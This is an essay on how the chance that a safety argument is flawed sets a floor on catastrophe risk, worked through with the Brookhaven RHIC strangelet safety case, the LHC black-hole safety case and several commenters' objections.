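Returning to the prior also answers the objection that a mistake could as easily have exaggerated the risk as hidden it. In Alexander's version of the objection, a bug might have hidden the incumbent's true chance of 999,999,999,999 in a trillion. He replies by imagining someone who knows nothing about the election and hears from an insane person that an angel has given the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance. Nobody would adopt this figure on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high. It provides no information, so the listener stays at 50%.

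The objection fails even if mistakes are equally likely to overstate or understate the risk. A report that gives a risk of one in a billion can overstate it by at most one in a billion, because a probability can't go below zero, but it can understate it by almost any amount. Suppose the true risk is zero for half of all flawed reports and one in a thousand for the other half. The average is 5 × 10⁻⁴. If the chance that a report is flawed is one in a thousand, the floor is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is five hundred times the reported figure and only half of what it would be if the true risk were one in a thousand for every flawed report.

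### What a failed proof leaves standing

Randall, the commenter on Schneier's blog who compared the collider to a pink unicorn, had another reason for thinking that a flawed proof of safety is little evidence of danger. Most of the reasons impalement is unlikely don't depend on his imaginary paper. Nobody has ever seen a unicorn, nobody has a special reason to expect one, and most people avoid being impaled by the horned animals that do exist. These reasons are simple and don't depend on tricky measurements, so they still hold if the paper is wrong. He thought that several simple arguments might support the collider's safety in the same way, such as that tiny black holes would vanish quickly and that similar collisions happen in the upper atmosphere all the time.

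This point is sound, because an estimate of the residual probability should take account of everything the reader knows apart from the failed argument. But a reader can't use the same evidence twice. The collider reports already rely on the cosmic ray argument, which is that nature makes similar or stronger collisions and planets and stars survive them. If the flaw is in that argument, the survival of planets and stars can't also be the reason for a low residual probability. Randall's unicorn sceptic doesn't have this problem, because the reasons he lists are separate from the paper.

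Some kinds of evidence are more likely than others to hold if a theory is wrong. *Dampening theoretical noise by arguing backwards*, by Sandberg, distinguishes forward from backward arguments about a disaster. A forward argument uses physics to work from cause to effect, for instance to show that a collider can't make black holes. It depends on the detailed theory and covers only that one danger. In a backward argument, one starts from a destroyed planet and checks whether anything able to destroy it is consistent with what people observe. The cosmic ray argument is of this kind. It covers mechanisms nobody has thought of, and even the planet-eating dragons in Sandberg's example, because it needs no theory of how energetic collisions might destroy a planet.

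He concludes that a backward argument covering ten risks does more to reduce the total risk than a forward argument about one of them, even if the backward argument is only half as likely to be right. That is reasonable if the ten risks are of similar size. Such evidence matters for the residual probability mainly because it would still hold if the theory of black holes were mistaken, provided that the natural collisions match the artificial ones.

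### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues argue that we don't have to avoid every action, even if no argument for safety is ever certain. For example, nobody can completely disprove that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. But there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. The expected losses from the two choices cancel, so either is acceptable.

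Rob Adams, another commenter on Schneier's blog, thought they had dismissed the problem too easily. He invented the "pencilet", a theory that all matter would turn into pencil if someone dropped a pencil fast enough. He assumed a 10⁻⁴ chance that physicists were wrong to reject the theory, and a 0.1 chance that it was true if they were wrong. Together these give a 10⁻⁵ chance of six billion deaths, which Adams counted as millions of expected deaths. The correct figure is 60,000, which is still far too high for the risk of dropping a pencil.

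The weak point is the 0.1 probability of catastrophe if the analysis is wrong. Adams says he chose it arbitrarily, to show that the method lets people do this. If the case against a theory made up as a joke contains a mistake, the theory's probability returns to its prior, which is tiny, rather than rising to 10%. Anyone could just as easily invent a theory that all matter will turn into pencil unless people keep dropping pencils, and there is no reason to believe one theory more than the other.

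The answer is less convincing for a new technology. The decision depends on the difference between the probability of catastrophe if people go ahead and the probability if they don't. For the pencil, both probabilities come from pure ignorance, so there is no reason to think they differ. But physicists have described specific ways a collider could cause disaster, such as a black hole that grows inside the Earth, and these can happen only if someone runs the machine. Leaving it off does not necessarily carry an equally large risk.

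Some commenters did name risks of not running the collider. Randall suggested that it might lead to physics that human survival later depends on, for example through interstellar travel or a new energy source. In the discussion of *When Not to Use Probabilities*, someone put the chance that the machine would save the world in the same range of "fuzzy small non-zeroness" as the chance that it would destroy it, and argued that opponents must show that running it is predictably worse than not running it. A third commenter, on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, said that scientists usually notice a new phenomenon through small effects before it becomes dangerous. What they learn can also protect people from natural hazards, as research on radioactivity did with radon.

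These benefits are real, but they don't automatically cancel the risk. Physicists who postpone an experiment can still run it later, when they may understand the danger better, so caution often causes only a delay, whereas nobody can reverse the destruction of the Earth. Nor can they count on noticing small effects first when the first instance of a hazard is the catastrophe. So the pencil reply applies to new technology only where the unknown harms and unknown benefits look about equally likely, and someone has to argue for that case by case.

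### Doubt about the argument itself

Ord and colleagues replied to doubts about their own paper that even a reader who is 90% sure it is wrong would still get an estimate within a factor of ten of its result. Greater doubt lowers the estimate further. In the one-in-a-billion example, it falls to about 10⁻⁸ for a reader who is 99% sure that the method is wrong and to 2 × 10⁻⁹ for one who is 99.9% sure.

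The calculation works because a weighted average of very unequal numbers is close to the largest number multiplied by its weight. This would favour any method that produces alarming results, whether or not the method is sound. If a rival method put the same risk at 50%, and a reader gave that method a 1% chance of being right, the reader's probability would be at least 0.5%. So the reply shows that a reader needs to be very confident that the correction is wrong to ignore it, but it is no evidence that the correction is right. A reader still needs some reason to give the method even a 10% chance.

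Doubt about the residual probability has a similar effect. A reader who thinks it is probably 10⁻⁶, but allows a 10% chance that it is 10⁻³, gets an average of about 10⁻⁴ and a floor of about 10⁻⁷. Almost the whole floor comes from that 10% chance, so the high values most need justifying.

### A million equally secure statements

Yudkowsky could not settle on a number. In *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* he described two contradictory judgements about the Large Hadron Collider. He would be more alarmed by a device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider, which implies that he put the collider's risk below one in a million. But he also concluded that he could not make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which implies a risk above one in a million.

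A commenter called Unknown showed that the two judgements make Yudkowsky's preferences circular. Suppose someone will draw one of a million such statements at random and destroy the Earth if it is false. Yudkowsky expects more than one of the statements to be false, so he would rather face the one-in-a-million device. Suppose instead that every number in the draw activates the device, and that someone then replaces the device with a statement, one number at a time. Yudkowsky should welcome every replacement, because he fears each statement less than the device. After a million replacements he faces the original draw, which he had ranked below the device. Someone could charge him a little for each replacement and then start again.

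Yudkowsky explained why he was torn. A person can invent more than a million far-fetched, mutually exclusive claims. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so they can't all be well above one in a million. But it is also extremely hard to be right a million times in a row.

One commenter was prepared to make the million statements because the Earth has already experienced many collisions at least as energetic as the collider's. Another pointed out that the usual version of this argument has a gap, which CERN's own safety researchers had explained and then closed with a different argument. The first commenter admitted that he had not known about the mechanism involved. His conclusion may still be right, but he had claimed better than one-in-a-million reliability for an incomplete argument.

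The best case for high confidence is *Advancing Certainty* (2010), a post by the pseudonymous writer komponisto on the community blog LessWrong. He thinks the million-statements test is misleading because it makes people imagine months of exhausting talk, in which anyone would eventually slip up, when a probability should measure the strength of the evidence. He asks readers to imagine a computer that holds their model of the world and produces thousands of verdicts in seconds, and to consider how many would be wrong. He argues that the model must include the chance that it is itself wrong, and that this chance needs reasons to support it. In the discussion he wrote more generally that a belief that uncertainty exceeds some minimum is "no more exempt from the requirements of justification" than any other belief.

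He also rejects appeals to past scientific failures such as Lord Kelvin's. He argues that scientists can identify their mistakes and avoid repeating them, so old mistakes are weaker evidence about current science. This is partly right, since nobody today would leave radioactive heat out of a calculation of the Earth's age. But correcting known mistakes doesn't remove unknown ones, and the recent checks of mathematics and AI papers found many errors in current work. One reply to komponisto cited experiments in which people who claimed to be 99% sure were wrong about 40% of the time. Such evidence provides the justification he asks for, although it concerns the probability that an analysis is wrong, not the residual probability of catastrophe if it is.

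He replied that such surveys should not raise every tiny probability to an everyday one. If physicists calculate an absurdly small chance that a marble statue will wave its arm, it would be silly to raise it to 0.01. A commenter agreed that the physics would stand, but said that anyone who saw a statue wave should suspect an elaborate prank, perhaps at odds of one in a million. The remaining probability here comes from a specific, ordinary alternative that the physicists' calculation doesn't cover, and we can estimate how often people play pranks.

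Komponisto's argument is strongest against high residual probabilities. He considers "hypothesis-privileging" (giving a claim serious attention without evidence that singles it out) a greater danger than overconfidence. Describing a way for the world to end doesn't make that outcome likely. A commenter on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* made the same point about a proposal to give any scientific minority view a one-in-a-thousand chance. If more than a thousand such views were mutually exclusive, their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

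Sandberg's figures for theoretical physics have this problem. He suggests that a paper predicting certain disaster has perhaps a 1% chance of being right, because most such papers turn out to be wrong. If a hundred papers each predicted an incompatible end of the world, those chances would add up to certainty. A reader can avoid this by first estimating one residual probability for all the ways the collider could destroy the Earth, known and unknown, and then dividing it among them. The probability assigned to a newly described mechanism would come mostly from the share for unknown ones, and the total would rise only if the new paper gave some evidence of danger.

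In the discussion of *Advancing Certainty*, a commenter used the same equation to ask whether doubt about one's arithmetic could justify buying lottery tickets. He put the chance that his calculation was right between 0.9 and 0.999, and the chance that the lottery was profitable if he had miscalculated between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴. These ranges put the floor between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁵, and six of those eight orders of magnitude come from the chance of profit given a miscalculation. He thought the usual mistake was to treat a wrong calculation as positive information about the right answer, when it leaves the prior roughly correct. Another commenter objected that even a small chance of profit could justify a ticket if the profit were large enough.

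A lottery has known rules and a long record from which to take that prior, but a collider at new energies has neither. Carlo Graziani, commenting on Schneier's blog, thought this made the exercise empty because, without data, the uncertainty is the same at the end of the calculation as at the beginning. He is right that the equation can't supply the missing number, but Ord and colleagues used it for the Large Hadron Collider to show how low that number would have to be for a given risk to be acceptable.

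## The flaws found in the Brookhaven collider's safety case

Ord and colleagues examined the safety case for an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, before turning to the Large Hadron Collider. Kent questioned RHIC's risk limits in 2000, and he and others found several mistakes in the reasoning behind them. Few safety analyses have had such close public scrutiny, so the case gives some idea of how a flaw affects a very small risk estimate.

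RHIC accelerates two beams of gold nuclei almost to the speed of light and collides them head-on. Its builders hoped to create a quark-gluon plasma, in which quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons, move almost freely. Each collision involves far less energy than a bat hitting a baseball, but concentrates it in the volume of an atomic nucleus.

Public concern about Brookhaven's collider, RHIC, began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter about black holes at Brookhaven with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. He did not think RHIC could make black holes, but he mentioned another danger, a hypothetical particle called a strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about RHIC's safety spread through the media, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Brookhaven's director asked four physicists,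 including Wilczek, for a report. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the collider.

### Strangelets and vacuum decay

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might have less energy than ordinary nuclei, in which case nuclei that touched it could become strange matter too.

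*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), the report of Brookhaven's panel, listed four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to make one, and the stable form of strange matter would have to carry a negative charge. The panel considered all four unlikely. A positively charged strangelet would repel other nuclei and sit harmlessly in the collider wall. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then attract another nucleus. Once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth and might eventually turn the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

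Vacuum decay would be worse. Physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its lowest energy state and that a violent enough disturbance could shift a small region into a lower one. The region would then expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### The cosmic ray argument

In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees found a way to limit the risk of vacuum decay without knowing the physics in detail. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, that have been colliding for billions of years. Suppose N natural collisions have been at least as violent as the collider's, and each had a probability p of starting a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then N × p. If none has happened, this number is unlikely to be much above one, so p is unlikely to be much above 1/N. A collider that makes n collisions therefore carries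 a risk of at most about n/N.

In the 2000 revision of their report, Busza and colleagues put N at about 10⁴⁷ for pairs of iron nuclei. Gold-like nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer in cosmic rays, so pairs of them collide about 10¹⁰ times less often, which leaves 10³⁷ collisions. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so the limit on the chance that it would trigger vacuum decay is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

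The speed of a collision's debris matters for strangelets, though not for vacuum decay. The Moon is the obvious place to look for natural strangelets, because it has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. But when a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the debris keeps moving fast, so a strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop and start growing. At RHIC the two nuclei have equal and opposite momentum, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. The Moon might therefore have lasted 4.5 billion years even if RHIC were dangerous.

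### From colliding cosmic rays to supernovae

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) looked for a place where head-on collisions also occur naturally.

1. Cosmic rays sometimes hit each other in space. In a few of these encounters two heavy nuclei of nearly equal energy meet from nearly opposite directions, so a strangelet could emerge at less than a tenth of the speed of light, slow enough to survive.
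2. Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. Given the abundance of heavy nuclei in cosmic rays, ten billion years of such encounters would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of a galaxy like ours.
3. Thin interstellar gas would bring the strangelets to rest within about five million years, and magnetic fields would keep them near where they formed.
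4. A star like the Sun forms from gas that once filled about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average.
5. A strangelet would consume its star and release enough energy to resemble a supernova.
6. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae per thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added another 50%, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹.

RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which gives an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over its planned ten years. Dar and his co-authors also found a limit a hundred times weaker for a strangelet that consumes its star too slowly to cause an explosion.

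Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the full argument. If each has a 10⁻⁴ chance of a mistake in calculation or modelling, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. That is 1.5 million times the yearly limit, and the chance of a mistake in a single step is 50,000 times the limit.

The 10⁻⁴ is an assumption, and the comparison leaves out the residual probability. The floor rises above 2 × 10⁻⁹ only if a mistake would leave a chance of disaster greater than about one in 1.5 million. Many mistakes would also not undermine the safety case, because Dar and colleagues chose pessimistic values almost everywhere. For example, they assumed that only the heaviest nuclei make strangelets, although counting iron as well would strengthen the limit enormously.

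### A "comfortable margin of error"

Busza and colleagues thought it unrealistic that collisions would produce only slow strangelets. They also thought that enough strangelets from collisions on the Moon would survive for the Moon's existence to be informative about the risk. They calculated how many dangerous strangelets the Moon would have received if RHIC were going to make one. That number depends on which natural collisions resemble RHIC's, and the limit on the risk is roughly one divided by it.

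| Collisions on the Moon taken to resemble RHIC's | Limit over ten years, 1999 version | Limit over ten years, 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | none | none |

In 1999 the panel wrote that the two middle cases still left "a comfortable margin of error". One of them allowed a one in 10,000 chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth. Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure. The panel dropped the phrase from the revised version and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. The new limits were ten times tighter because the calculation now accounted for strangelets breaking up at RHIC as well as on the Moon.

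Kent later guessed at the source of the confusion. If RHIC were certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would have received about 10,000 of them in the weaker of the middle cases and would almost certainly not have survived. The Moon's survival excludes only a disaster that is close to certain, though it looks overwhelmingly reassuring. If RHIC's chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the Moon would have received one strangelet on average and would have had a 37% chance of receiving none, so its survival would hardly be surprising.

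Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Their limit allows for an average of one dangerous strangelet over that period, which would mean a 63% chance that the Earth would be destroyed in that time.

The journal version of Kent's article, published in 2004, mistakenly doubled the panel's weakest limits, giving one in 5,000 for the original report and one in 50,000 for the revision. Kent corrected them to one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 in July 2015, after Eric Johnson queried the figures. The panel's 1999 report also contains an error. Its main text gives a rate of 2 × 10¹³ iron collisions a second on the Moon and a total of 10²⁸ over five billion years, but that rate would produce about 3 × 10³⁰. The figures in its appendix imply a rate of about 6 × 10¹⁰ a second, which does give 10²⁸. Neither error affects the panel's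 limits or Kent's criticism.

Kent's main complaint was that the limits, even when stated correctly, were too weak given what was at stake. With six billion people alive, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He also compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk to a small group of people below one in a million. Scaling that standard up to the world's population would require a risk of catastrophe below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova limit, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the number of people on Earth.

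De Rújula's reaction is partly justified, because 2 × 10⁻⁸ is the largest risk that the evidence doesn't rule out, not an estimate of the risk, and Kent himself stressed that the true figure could be zero. But Kent is right that anyone who offers the limit alone as sufficient reassurance has to be willing to accept a risk of that size.

### Gaps in the physics

A limit can be correct even if it is misdescribed, but Kent's 2000 paper also listed ways in which the limits themselves might fail. The most important concerns strangelets that eventually decay. A strangelet that lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years could stop inside the Earth and start growing. In interstellar space, the same strangelet would decay long before a star formed around it, so the supernova rate would provide no evidence about this risk.

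A strangelet's lifetime doesn't matter on the Moon, where it would meet solid matter at once. But the lunar limits fail if only slow strangelets survive, or if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make them. Neither argument rules out a strangelet with the right combination of properties. Busza and colleagues accepted this in their revision and wrote that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They thought the combination highly contrived and relied on theoretical reasons to believe that dangerous strangelets do not exist. That may well be sensible, but it is a different safety case from the one Brookhaven had publicized. Kent understood that the US government had authorized the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still referred readers to that version in April 2003.

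Kent also questioned the panel's claim that positive strangelets pose no threat whatsoever. Pressure inside the Sun would overcome the electrical repulsion that makes them harmless on Earth. A positive strangelet could reach the Sun if engineers reused a contaminated detector part in a solar probe. He thought the danger was small, but the panel had not considered it.

### Only survivors can look back

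The next flaw was in the cosmic ray argument. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. If vacuum decay typically sterilized each region of the universe every 10,000 years, a few regions would still escape for billions of years by luck, and any observers would live in one of them. They would see a long history without such a catastrophe, as we do. Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

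Ord and colleagues call this a flaw in an argument that was pivotal to RHIC's safety assessment, and note that the machine had been running for five years before anyone fixed it. The criticism is fair for vacuum decay, because news of a distant catastrophe would arrive at the same moment as the catastrophe itself. It is less fair for strangelets, because the evidence there is mostly free of the bias. People could have seen that the Moon had been converted into strange matter, or counted too many supernovae in other galaxies.

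Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to repair the argument. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions would stay intact for long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They compared this date with estimates of when habitable planets form and concluded with 99.9% confidence that catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven report implied that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as a collider would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

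Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that the repair contained a "fundamental error". If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the formation date can't be used to estimate the rate. The inference works only if a catastrophe can also prevent planets from forming later, which an asteroid or a strangelet would not do. Kent does not discuss vacuum decay separately, but it would presumably prevent planets from forming in the space it had swept through, so the repair may hold for the danger where it was most needed.

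He also disputed the factor of a thousand, which might be only ten on the panel's most cautious assumptions. That change alone would make the limit 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

### Whether the episode supports the floor

The episode supports the claim that the error probability is far larger than one in a billion. Leading physicists wrote the safety case under intense public attention and still overlooked strangelets that decay. The selection effect went unnoticed for 22 years after Hut and Rees published their argument, although the physicist Brandon Carter had described such effects in 1974. One safety case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but these flaws would be very surprising if only one in a million arguments of this quality failed.

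The fall in the published limit from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² does not show that the flaws hardly mattered. The lower figure came from a different argument, which took one of its two factors from the Brookhaven report and drew a serious objection of its own. It also did not close the gap that Kent had found in the supernova argument, because the repair is weakest for strangelets.

None of the critics found any sign of danger, which counts against a high floor. Each flaw removed a reason for confidence but left the theoretical case against negative strangelets unchanged. Readers who learned of the flaws therefore still had reason to keep the residual probability low, though how low depends on how much they trusted that theory. The panel called its theoretical arguments compelling but never quantified them, so the safety case does not establish that the residual probability is below one in 1.5 million,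 the level at which the floor would drop beneath the supernova limit.

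## The Large Hadron Collider and the limit of acceptable risk

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva is a ring 27 kilometres around. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, designed it to collide protons at 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), about seven times the energy of the strongest earlier machine. By the time it was ready to start in 2008, most of the public worry was that it might make a microscopic black hole, which would settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

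In Einstein's theory, gravity between two protons is far too weak for a collision to make a black hole, and the Brookhaven panel said in 1999 that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make one. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions too small to notice. With n extra dimensions, the force of gravity at short distances would grow as 1/r²⁺ⁿ instead of 1/r², and could become strong at the LHC's energies. CERN replied in a 2003 report that such black holes would evaporate at once. In 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation, questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work. The legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts this history in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

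### Three layers of defence

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three reasons why any black holes the LHC produced would be harmless. Each reason applies if the one before it fails.

The first is evaporation. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes radiate and lose mass, and one from the LHC would be gone in about 10⁻²⁶ seconds. Nobody has observed this radiation, and Giddings and Mangano concede that Hawking's derivation used apparently invalid assumptions. They reply that physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. They also argue more generally that in quantum theory an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it. Ordinary particles could carry away every conserved property of a black hole made from quarks, so no such law would prevent its decay.

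If black holes don't evaporate, most of those made at the collider would still start out charged, because they would form from electrically charged quarks. Cosmic rays would have made such black holes too, moving at nearly the speed of light, but matter slows charged objects by well-understood electrical forces. The Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop those well above 100 TeV. Both have survived billions of years of cosmic rays, so stable charged black holes either don't exist or do no harm.

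This second defence fails only if black holes lose their charge but don't evaporate. They would lose it through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles. This mechanism depends on quantum principles much like those behind evaporation, and Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which one happens without the other. They still allow for discharge without evaporation, because discharge takes place outside the black hole's horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape, while evaporation involves both sides of it.

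The physicist Michael Peskin calls a neutral, stable black hole "slippery" in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?* (2008). One made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth or the Sun, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay, so the survival of the Earth and Sun isn't evidence that the LHC is safe. Giddings and Mangano therefore calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow. It grows quickly only while the stronger, extra-dimensional gravity dominates. If ordinary gravity takes over at distances below about 20 nanometres, the Sun would burn out before the black hole did any harm. With four or more extra dimensions, growth would typically take about 100 billion years, but with two it might take only tens of thousands of years.

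For the cases in which a black hole would grow quickly, they looked at white dwarfs, the dense remnants of burnt-out stars. A white dwarf can stop even a black hole that interacts only weakly with matter, which would then consume the star about 10,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Their survival rules out stable black holes if ordinary gravity takes over at any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. The growth argument covers everything below 20 nanometres, so together the two arguments cover all distances. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further check, though it depends on what the most energetic cosmic rays are made of.

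### How many expected deaths

Ord and colleagues asked how low the floor would have to be for the LHC to be worth running. They counted only the 6.5 billion people then alive, although they thought the loss of all future generations might well be worse. If l is the largest acceptable number of expected deaths, then

6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) ≤ l.

Since P(X) can't be smaller than the floor, this requires

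P(X|¬A) P(¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × l.

With a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the floor must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They assumed an error probability of 10⁻⁴, which they considered generous after the flaw in Brookhaven's safety case. The residual probability must therefore be below 0.15% (1.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴). They thought it too bold to assume such a low value without a substantial argument, and concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word. They stressed that the numbers were only illustrative.

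The table gives the expected deaths from the floor alone, so that a reader can apply any limit.

| Error probability | Residual probability 10% | Residual probability 0.1% | Residual probability one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 6.5 million | 65,000 | 65 |
| 10⁻³ | 650,000 | 6,500 | 6.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 65,000 | 650 | 0.65 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 650 | 6.5 | 0.0065 |

A residual probability of 0.1% passes the 1,000-death test if the error probability is 10⁻⁴, but fails if it is 10⁻³. At an error probability of 10⁻⁴, a limit of one expected death would require a residual probability below about 1.5 in a million, while a limit of 100,000 would allow 15%. Kent's benchmark from British nuclear waste rules, a risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, would require a residual probability of 10⁻¹¹. Counting a trillion future lives as well, with the limit still at 1,000 deaths, would require a residual probability below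 0.001%.

A tenfold change in any of these inputs has the same effect on the result. The residual probability matters most because it is the least known, and the outer columns of the table differ by a factor of 100,000.

The limit is a value judgement and should depend on what the experiment is worth. Johnson notes that supporters of particle physics usually concede that it brings no return as an investment, although the World Wide Web came out of planning for the LHC. The American judge Richard Posner observed that critics therefore cannot show that the costs exceed the benefits. For the same reason, supporters cannot show that the benefits justify 1,000 expected deaths.

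### Whether three layers lower the error probability

Ord and colleagues praised the layered structure but didn't calculate how much it should lower the error probability. For black holes, a figure much lower than 10⁻⁴ is defensible.

If a reader allows a 1% chance that black holes don't evaporate, a 5% chance that they lose their charge if they don't evaporate, and a 1% chance that the argument from growth and dense stars is wrong if both are true, the chance that all three defences fail is 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is a twentieth of the figure that Ord and his co-authors granted. These percentages are illustrative, but someone who trusts modern physics could hardly call them overconfident. The first two defences also support each other, because if something unknown stops black holes from evaporating, it probably stops them from losing their charge too, and the second defence then holds.

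Even if all three fail, the LHC can't destroy the Earth with a black hole unless extra dimensions exist, have the right size and make gravity strong at the collider's energies. Giddings and Mangano write that most physicists find this possibility fascinating but somewhat unlikely. If we assume it has a 1% chance of being true, the floor is 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 325 expected deaths. This is below the limit of 1,000 expected deaths but far above a limit of one.

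This reasoning covers only black holes. Ellis, Giudice and three colleagues in CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group also considered other dangers in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). They compared the chance of making a strangelet in the LHC to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. They argued that the LHC is less likely to make strangelets than Brookhaven's collider because its collisions are at least as hot and contain a lower density of protons and neutrons. That is a good reason to think the LHC adds little strangelet risk, but their case that Brookhaven's collider was safe relied partly on the Moon and supernova arguments that Kent had criticized.

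Ellis and colleagues inferred from the universe's continued existence that cosmic rays don't cause vacuum decay. This inference is weak because of survivor bias, which Tegmark and Bostrom had pointed out three years earlier. The lower limit on the risk estimate for the whole experiment has to cover vacuum decay and every other danger, including any that nobody has thought of, so three good arguments that black holes pose no danger can't justify a very low error probability for the whole safety case.

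### The physicists' case

Most physicists begin the safety argument with collisions that have already happened in nature. Ellis and colleagues calculate that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10³¹. Ellis and colleagues also point out that a single LHC collision releases about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes.

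Peskin stresses that no theory predicts the danger, which appears only after a series of guesses about how current theories might be wrong. He adds that the model in which Unruh's black holes fail to radiate violates a symmetry of relativity, and that experiments exclude such a violation at the LHC's energies. He also says that his well-informed colleagues were planning sabbaticals in Geneva and none were moving to Melbourne, but this shows only that they were sincere. The need for several separate theoretical failures, however, is a real argument for a low residual probability, and Ord and his co-authors had found such an argument missing.

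In *Talking About LHC Safety* (2008), the physicist Sean Carroll writes that the LHC will do nothing that "the Universe hasn't previously done many times over". He says this argument does not presume an understanding of physics at high energies, because any dangerous black holes would have had other visible effects. That claim is too strong for black holes that pass easily through matter. To know that white dwarfs would have stopped these black holes and been destroyed by them, physicists had to calculate how often cosmic rays make black holes, how matter slows them and how they grow.

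Carroll answers the objection that nobody can be perfectly sure with the example of a jar of tomato sauce. The jar might contain a mutated virus that would wipe out humanity, but people still open it. As with the dropped pencil, a non-zero chance of disaster can't be enough to forbid an action. But people have opened a great many jars without disaster, which directly supports the low estimate. The LHC has a comparable record only if natural collisions are equivalent to artificial ones, which is the point in dispute.

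None of these physicists was responding to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, whose preprint came out later in 2008. Mangano came closest to discussing a number with them, in a talk at their institute in Oxford. He said that if the laws of physics allowed dangerous black holes, the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance is that small because the star should have received about 92 fatal black holes, and it would have survived only if it had received none. Johnson presents the figure as a probability of disaster, although his footnote explains what Mangano meant. Like any reported probability, the figure holds only if the calculation behind it is right.

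CERN generally avoided giving probabilities. Its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, said in 2007 that officials had been instructed to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small. The astronomer Martin Rees put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, which would mean up to 130 expected deaths. John Ellis of CERN then contacted him, and later told colleagues that Rees had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

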